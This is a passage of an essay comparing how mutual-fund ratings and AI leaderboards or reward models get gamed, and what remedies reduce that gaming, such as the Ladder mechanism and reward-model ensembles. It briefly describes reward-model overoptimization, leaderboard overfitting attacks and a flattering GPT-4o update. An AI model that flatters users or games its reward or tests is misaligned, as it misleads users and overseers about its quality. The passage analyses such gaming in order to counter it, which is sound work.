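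The model assumes that gaming ability is worthless to the reader, which isn't always true. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on Brazil, compares similar students who took the same test either to assess their school or to enter a top university. The score gap between rich and poor students was wider when admission depended on the test, probably because richer students prepared for it. Yet those scores better predicted how students later did at university. If a reader cares about q + a instead of q, the score explains 50% of the variation in that sum when k is 0, 100% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 2. Fund investors benefit from a company's ability to cut costs, but not from its skill at changing categories.

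### Relying on the score less

A reader whose decisions set the reward can reduce gaming by giving the score less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. In their example, quality and gaming ability are again independent and vary equally, and the weight that the reader puts on the score takes the place of k. Their formula gives these errors, as a share of the variance of quality:

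| Weight on the score | How the reader chose it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignored gaming | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Best response to the gaming that this weight causes | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Set lower on purpose to discourage gaming | 0.29 |

Trusting the score completely is no better than ignoring it, since both give an error of 1.00. The lowest weight works best only if the reader sticks to it. Once companies game the score less, the best weight for it is 0.74, and the reader will be tempted to move up to that.

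Fund investors can't use this method, because one investor who gives the star ratings less weight has no effect on what fund companies do, but an AI developer can, because it decides how strongly a reward model influences training.

Ball shows how a rater could do the same on its readers' behalf. The rater combines several measures into one score, giving less weight to some to discourage gaming and more weight to others to keep the score right on average. Readers must not see the separate measures, or they would undo the weights. Morningstar could hardly hide them, because fund returns are public, but a leaderboard could if it kept its results on individual questions private.

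### The case for secrecy

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole subject if they couldn't predict the questions. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how people game measures they can predict. U.S. News publishes the weights in its ranking of American law schools. Some schools have admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some have created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. Public report cards led some American hospitals to avoid very sick patients.

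They propose a lottery with known rules. Suppose a worker has ten units of effort to divide between two tasks, and one is slightly easier. If both pay the same, the worker puts all ten units into the easy one. Now suppose the employer announces that a coin toss will decide which task counts for three quarters of the pay and which for one quarter. Putting everything into the easy task earns either 7.5 or 2.5, while an even split earns 5 for certain. Both average 5, so a worker who dislikes risk will divide the effort more evenly.

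Hiding the scheme makes the worker bear more risk, and the employer has to pay for that. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for effort to be balanced across tasks. Fund companies may not be risk-averse enough, since a company with 40 funds can tolerate bad luck in one of them, and a fund just below a cutoff may even want more risk.

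A lottery might still work against portfolio pumping. After each month ends, Morningstar could pick one of the last ten trading days at random and rate every fund using its value on that day. A manager who pushed up prices on a single day would have only a one in ten chance of benefiting. The formula could stay public, and anyone could check the ratings once Morningstar announced the day.

### What secrecy costs

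Keeping the formula secret permanently would prevent outsiders from checking the rater. Because Morningstar publishes its formula, Kim could test for pumping, and Ben-David's team could calculate which funds would gain stars in June 2002. Morningstar also collects licensing fees from companies it rates. If it hid the formula, investors would have to trust that those fees didn't influence the ratings.

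People can also work out a secret formula from the scores it produces. If a credit score is a weighted sum of six facts about a borrower, seven borrowers who compare their facts and exact scores can usually calculate all the weights. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions an attempt in Germany to reconstruct the SCHUFA credit-scoring algorithm from data donated by the public. An analyst studying star ratings would have thousands of funds to work with every month. Large fund companies could afford such an analyst more easily than small ones, so secrecy might increase the differences in gaming ability that cause the harm.

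Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, to measure another drawback of secrecy. They simulated a lender whose rule was designed to withstand gaming by applicants who knew it. The lender's accuracy was about nine percentage points lower when applicants had to guess the rule from a few other people's results than when they knew it. With 4,096 examples each, applicants guessed better, but accuracy was still about four points lower.

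The rule's bar was high on the assumption that good borrowers would improve their applications enough to clear it, and many who guessed wrong fell short. One applicant in the simulation would have been approved on her real details, but she changed her application because almost everyone she knew on the site had been refused, and the lender turned her down. Applicants with few contacts generally did worse.

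The lender in this experiment made its problem worse by assuming that applicants knew the rule it had hidden. A lender that could predict what applicants would guess about the rule would do better, and Ghalme and colleagues found other cases in which secrecy improved accuracy.

A rater can also reveal part of the rule. In an example adapted from *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one at a cost of three quarters of what a loan is worth. If the lender publishes its rule, imitating is worth the cost. If the lender says only that it uses one of two rules, and the imitation would work under just one of them, the applicant has an even chance of getting the loan, which isn't worth the cost. But revealing too little can hurt qualified people who don't know what to show. A technology firm might tell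 job candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions, and a leaderboard's operator can do the same with its test.

### Recording every attempt

Incubation would mislead buyers less if companies had to register every new fund publicly before its record began and report the results of discarded funds beside those of the funds they kept. Evans found that leaving out returns from before a fund had a ticker removed the incubation bias from the data, which is indirect evidence that registration would give ordinary buyers a similar correction. Companies could still experiment with incubated funds, a freedom Garavito found valuable, but their failures would be public. The rule would also have to cover affiliated companies, or a sponsor could spread its attempts among them.

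Arena could similarly publish the score of every private variant, as Singh and colleagues proposed. Developers would object that this tells competitors about unreleased models. A milder rule would require Arena to publish only how many variants each developer tested and how many votes each variant received. Readers could then estimate how much of the winning variant's score came from luck, but not how much came from choosing the variant that voters liked best.

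Another approach is to limit how much of an earlier record counts. Morningstar already does this for model portfolios, which are lists of investments that advisers can copy for their clients. A provider may submit many years of earlier results, but Morningstar counts at most 18 months from before it activated the portfolio in its database. In one of its examples, a portfolio with 20 years of earlier results entered the database on September 1, 2020. It still had no stars at the end of 2021, because 18 months plus the 16 since then fell short of 36. (Portfolios linked to a rated account that follows the same strategy can use that account's history.)

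Under the earlier assumptions about luck, the limit reduces the advantage by only about 30%. Without it, the best of ten unskilled funds leads its category by 4.4 points a year over three years. If a company can choose only on the first 18 months, the best fund leads by 6.3 points a year over that period and, on average, by nothing over the next 18 months, so its three-year lead is 3.1 points a year. Counting no results from before a fund opened would remove the advantage entirely, but investors would have to wait three years after the opening to see its first rating.

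Waiting is a much smaller burden for an AI leaderboard than for a fund rating. Arena already labels early scores "preliminary", but it could also discard all votes cast before a model's release. The model would then need a few thousand new votes, which a popular site can collect in far less time than the three years needed for a fund's return record.

### Freezing the comparison group

A fund can gain a star by changing category because Morningstar compares its old returns with those of its new category. Morningstar could instead compare each month's return with the category the fund belonged to that month, so that joining a category with weak past returns would no longer help. The fund could still benefit if its new competitors did badly after it arrived, but that is harder to predict.

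Simply keeping funds in their old categories for several years would be a mistake. The manager of a small-company fund could then buy large companies when they were doing well and still be compared with small-company funds. A frozen record of past performance is also less informative after a real change of strategy, since success with bonds is weak evidence of skill with stocks. Morningstar would still need to suspend ratings in such cases, as it does now.

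Benchmark changes have a simpler remedy. Mullally and Rossi propose on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that funds compare past returns with the index they named at the time. They argue that this rule would close the loophole and still let funds change their strategy or benchmark for the future. The main drawback is a slightly more complicated chart.

AI leaderboards face a similar problem when they retire models or replace tests. Arena could keep a few old models in a small share of its contests to keep new scores comparable with old ones. Visitors would sometimes get worse answers, and Arena would pay to keep the old models running. On fixed tests, keeping the same questions makes scores comparable over the years but gives the answers more time to leak into training data.

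### Scores without steps

A continuous score would remove the sudden reward at a cutoff. Morningstar adopted one for fees in April 2026, when it changed its Medalist Rating, the separate assessment of a fund's prospects. According to the Morningstar methodology, the price score is

price score = 5 × (1 − fee percentile) − 2.5

where the cheapest fund in a category has a percentile of 0. A fund at the 72nd percentile gets −1.10. For active funds the price score has a weight of 30%, so the fee lowers this fund's total by 0.33. In explaining the change, Morningstar (2025) said that the new score reflects even small differences in fees and avoids sharp jumps between levels.

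The jumps return when Morningstar converts the total into a medal. An active fund needs more than 0.5 for Bronze, 0.8 for Silver and 1.2 for Gold. The other 70% of the total comes from scores of −2 to 2 for the fund's people, investment process and parent company. If a fund gets 1 for people, 1 for process and 0 for parent, those scores contribute 0.63 to the total. With an average fee, the fund gets Bronze. It would need a fee in about the cheapest 39% of its category for Silver and in the cheapest 12% for Gold.

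A company just short of Silver therefore has a reason to cut its fee, and its investors keep the savings. A cutoff does much less harm when the easiest way to cross it is to improve the product.

Morningstar also stopped awarding fixed proportions of medals, because investors disliked seeing a fund's rating change when only other funds had changed. Fixed thresholds reduce that problem, though a fund's fee percentile still depends on its competitors. But without fixed proportions, Morningstar can please its clients by giving more high grades. The number of Gold and Silver ratings rose when it applied the new Medalist method to existing assessments. Morningstar plans to review the thresholds at least once a year, and outsiders should watch whether medals become easier to earn, especially in Australia and New Zealand, where Morningstar planned to let fund managers pay for a Medalist Rating from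 June 2026. It says the fee does not depend on the result.

Morningstar has no plans to change the star rating. Publishing a decimal score beside the stars would probably achieve little, because Del Guercio and Tkac found that funds that rose in the percentile ranking without gaining a star attracted no significant extra money. The decimal score would have to replace the stars to have much effect, and even then brokers might create a new cutoff by screening for funds above 4.0.

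The AI leaderboard Arena gives models continuous scores, but developers advertise their ranks, which move in steps. Arena could instead draw attention to the chance that one model's answer beats another's, which is close to even among the leading models.

### Asking analysts instead

Analysts can notice things that a formula based on past returns can't, such as the departure of a good manager. Morningstar introduced forward-looking Analyst Ratings in 2011, with the same five grades as today's Medalist Rating. Armstrong, Genc and Verbeek (2014), in *Going for Gold*, found little evidence that highly rated funds did better over the next six months.

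The later version was more favorable. In *How independent research can improve investment decisions*, Genc and Verbeek (2018) report that Gold funds beat funds without a medal by 1.2% a year after adjusting for risk. This gap is close to the one-point gap that Morningstar found between five-star and one-star funds, though the two comparisons used different groups and methods. Silver and Bronze ratings did not predict performance. According to Armstrong, Genc and Verbeek (2017), investors who followed the best grade would have done well, but the finer distinctions between grades would not have helped them.

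Analysts can also make consistent mistakes. *Are Subjective Expectations Formed as in Rational Expectations Models of Active Management?* reconstructs the returns that Morningstar's analysts expected from stock funds. They expected a fund that doubled in size to do 0.10 percentage points a year better, while a statistical model trained on past returns predicted it would do 0.15 points worse. The model's Gold funds beat the analysts' Gold funds by 1.14 points a year. The model's estimate of the effect of size is open to dispute, because Reuter and Zitzewitz found no measurable harm from growth near the star cutoffs, but the better performance of its Gold funds is harder to dispute.

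The supply of analysts is also limited. Morningstar had 72 covering stock funds in 2020, and since 2017 it has used an algorithm to rate funds they don't cover. That algorithm originally imitated the analysts. The version introduced in April 2026 is simpler, and Morningstar shows users more of its inputs. This makes the rating easier to check but also gives fund companies another formula to study. They have reason to study it because the analysts' ratings affect flows up to 82% as much as the stars do.

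Human judgment is most useful when it can overrule the total. An active fund with the lowest fee in its category, the top score of 2 for both people and parent, and −1 for process would total 1.205, just enough for Gold. Morningstar would cap it at Neutral because of the process score. OpenAI had no such cap when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

### Hidden tests and fewer answers

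Hiding the answers to a test doesn't protect it if contestants can submit repeatedly and see every score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits 400 sets of random guesses, keeps those that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, the combined entry would score about 57% on the contest but only 50% on new questions.

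Their remedy, called the Ladder, gives contestants less information. It reveals an entry's score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the version meant for real contests, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two entries. The random-guess attack soon stalls because each improvement makes the next one less likely.

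Under the usual system, which reveals every score almost exactly, the attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of hidden answers. Under the Ladder, the worst possible error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n. Blum and Hardt prove that no system can do better than the square root of log(k)/n.

They tried the Ladder on 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the result suggests the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulated attack and the proofs.

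Contestants can weaken the protection by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone opens ten accounts, the organizer needs about ten times as much. A developer with 27 private variants on Arena has a similar advantage if the rules treat each one as a separate contestant. The protection also prevents honest contestants from telling whether a small change helped.

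Hidden questions are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's audits found faults in many public programming tasks, and similar faults in a private test could go unnoticed for years. The organizer could keep the questions secret while they are in use and publish them after replacing them.

Mutual funds already have a hidden test, because nobody can see next year's returns. Morningstar could still borrow the Ladder's margin and change a fund's stars only when its rank passes a cutoff by a few percentiles. It now changes them whenever the rank crosses a cutoff, and many upgraded funds lose the new star a month later. With a margin, fewer funds would gain or lose stars by luck, and adding one or two basis points to a fund's return on the last day of the month would rarely raise its rating. But two funds with the same record could then have different stars because one had been rated higher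 before.

### Several reward models and shorter training

A developer can train a model against the average score of several reward models, so that an answer has to do well with all of them. If each reward model's errors have a variance of 1 and any two have a correlation of r, the average of m reward models has an error variance of

r + (1 − r)/m

With r = 0.5, averaging five reward models reduces the variance to 0.6. Averaging twenty reduces it only to 0.525, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. If all of them learned from people who preferred long answers, they will probably all reward length. Using the lowest score instead of the average makes it harder to exploit one faulty reward model, but it doesn't remove a fault they all share.

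Reward models with different origins would probably share fewer faults. But in the RewardBench 2 experiments, reward models from a different lineage than the language model often failed to improve it. Running several also takes more compute.

A fund investor can look for funds with both five stars and a Gold medal. The two ratings aren't independent, because low fees help with both. Morningstar's analysts also consider past performance when they judge a fund's managers and investment process, so a fund with a lucky record may do well on both ratings.

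Another way to reduce overoptimization is to limit how far training can move a model, so that training stops before the answers get worse. The SEC's rule on fund names is a rough equivalent, since it limits how far a fund can move from the investments its name suggests. Both limits restrict useful changes along with harmful ones. A manager may have to pass up good investments outside the fund's style, and training may stop before a language model has learned all it could from the reward model.

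No single distance is safe for every model, as the experiment with legal questions showed. Developers therefore need to check answers during training against something more reliable than the reward model, such as expert judgment or questions with known answers, and stop training when those results no longer improve. If they check too often and keep whichever version does best, they will start to overfit that test as well. The Ladder's rule of reporting a new result only when it is clearly better than the last could help.
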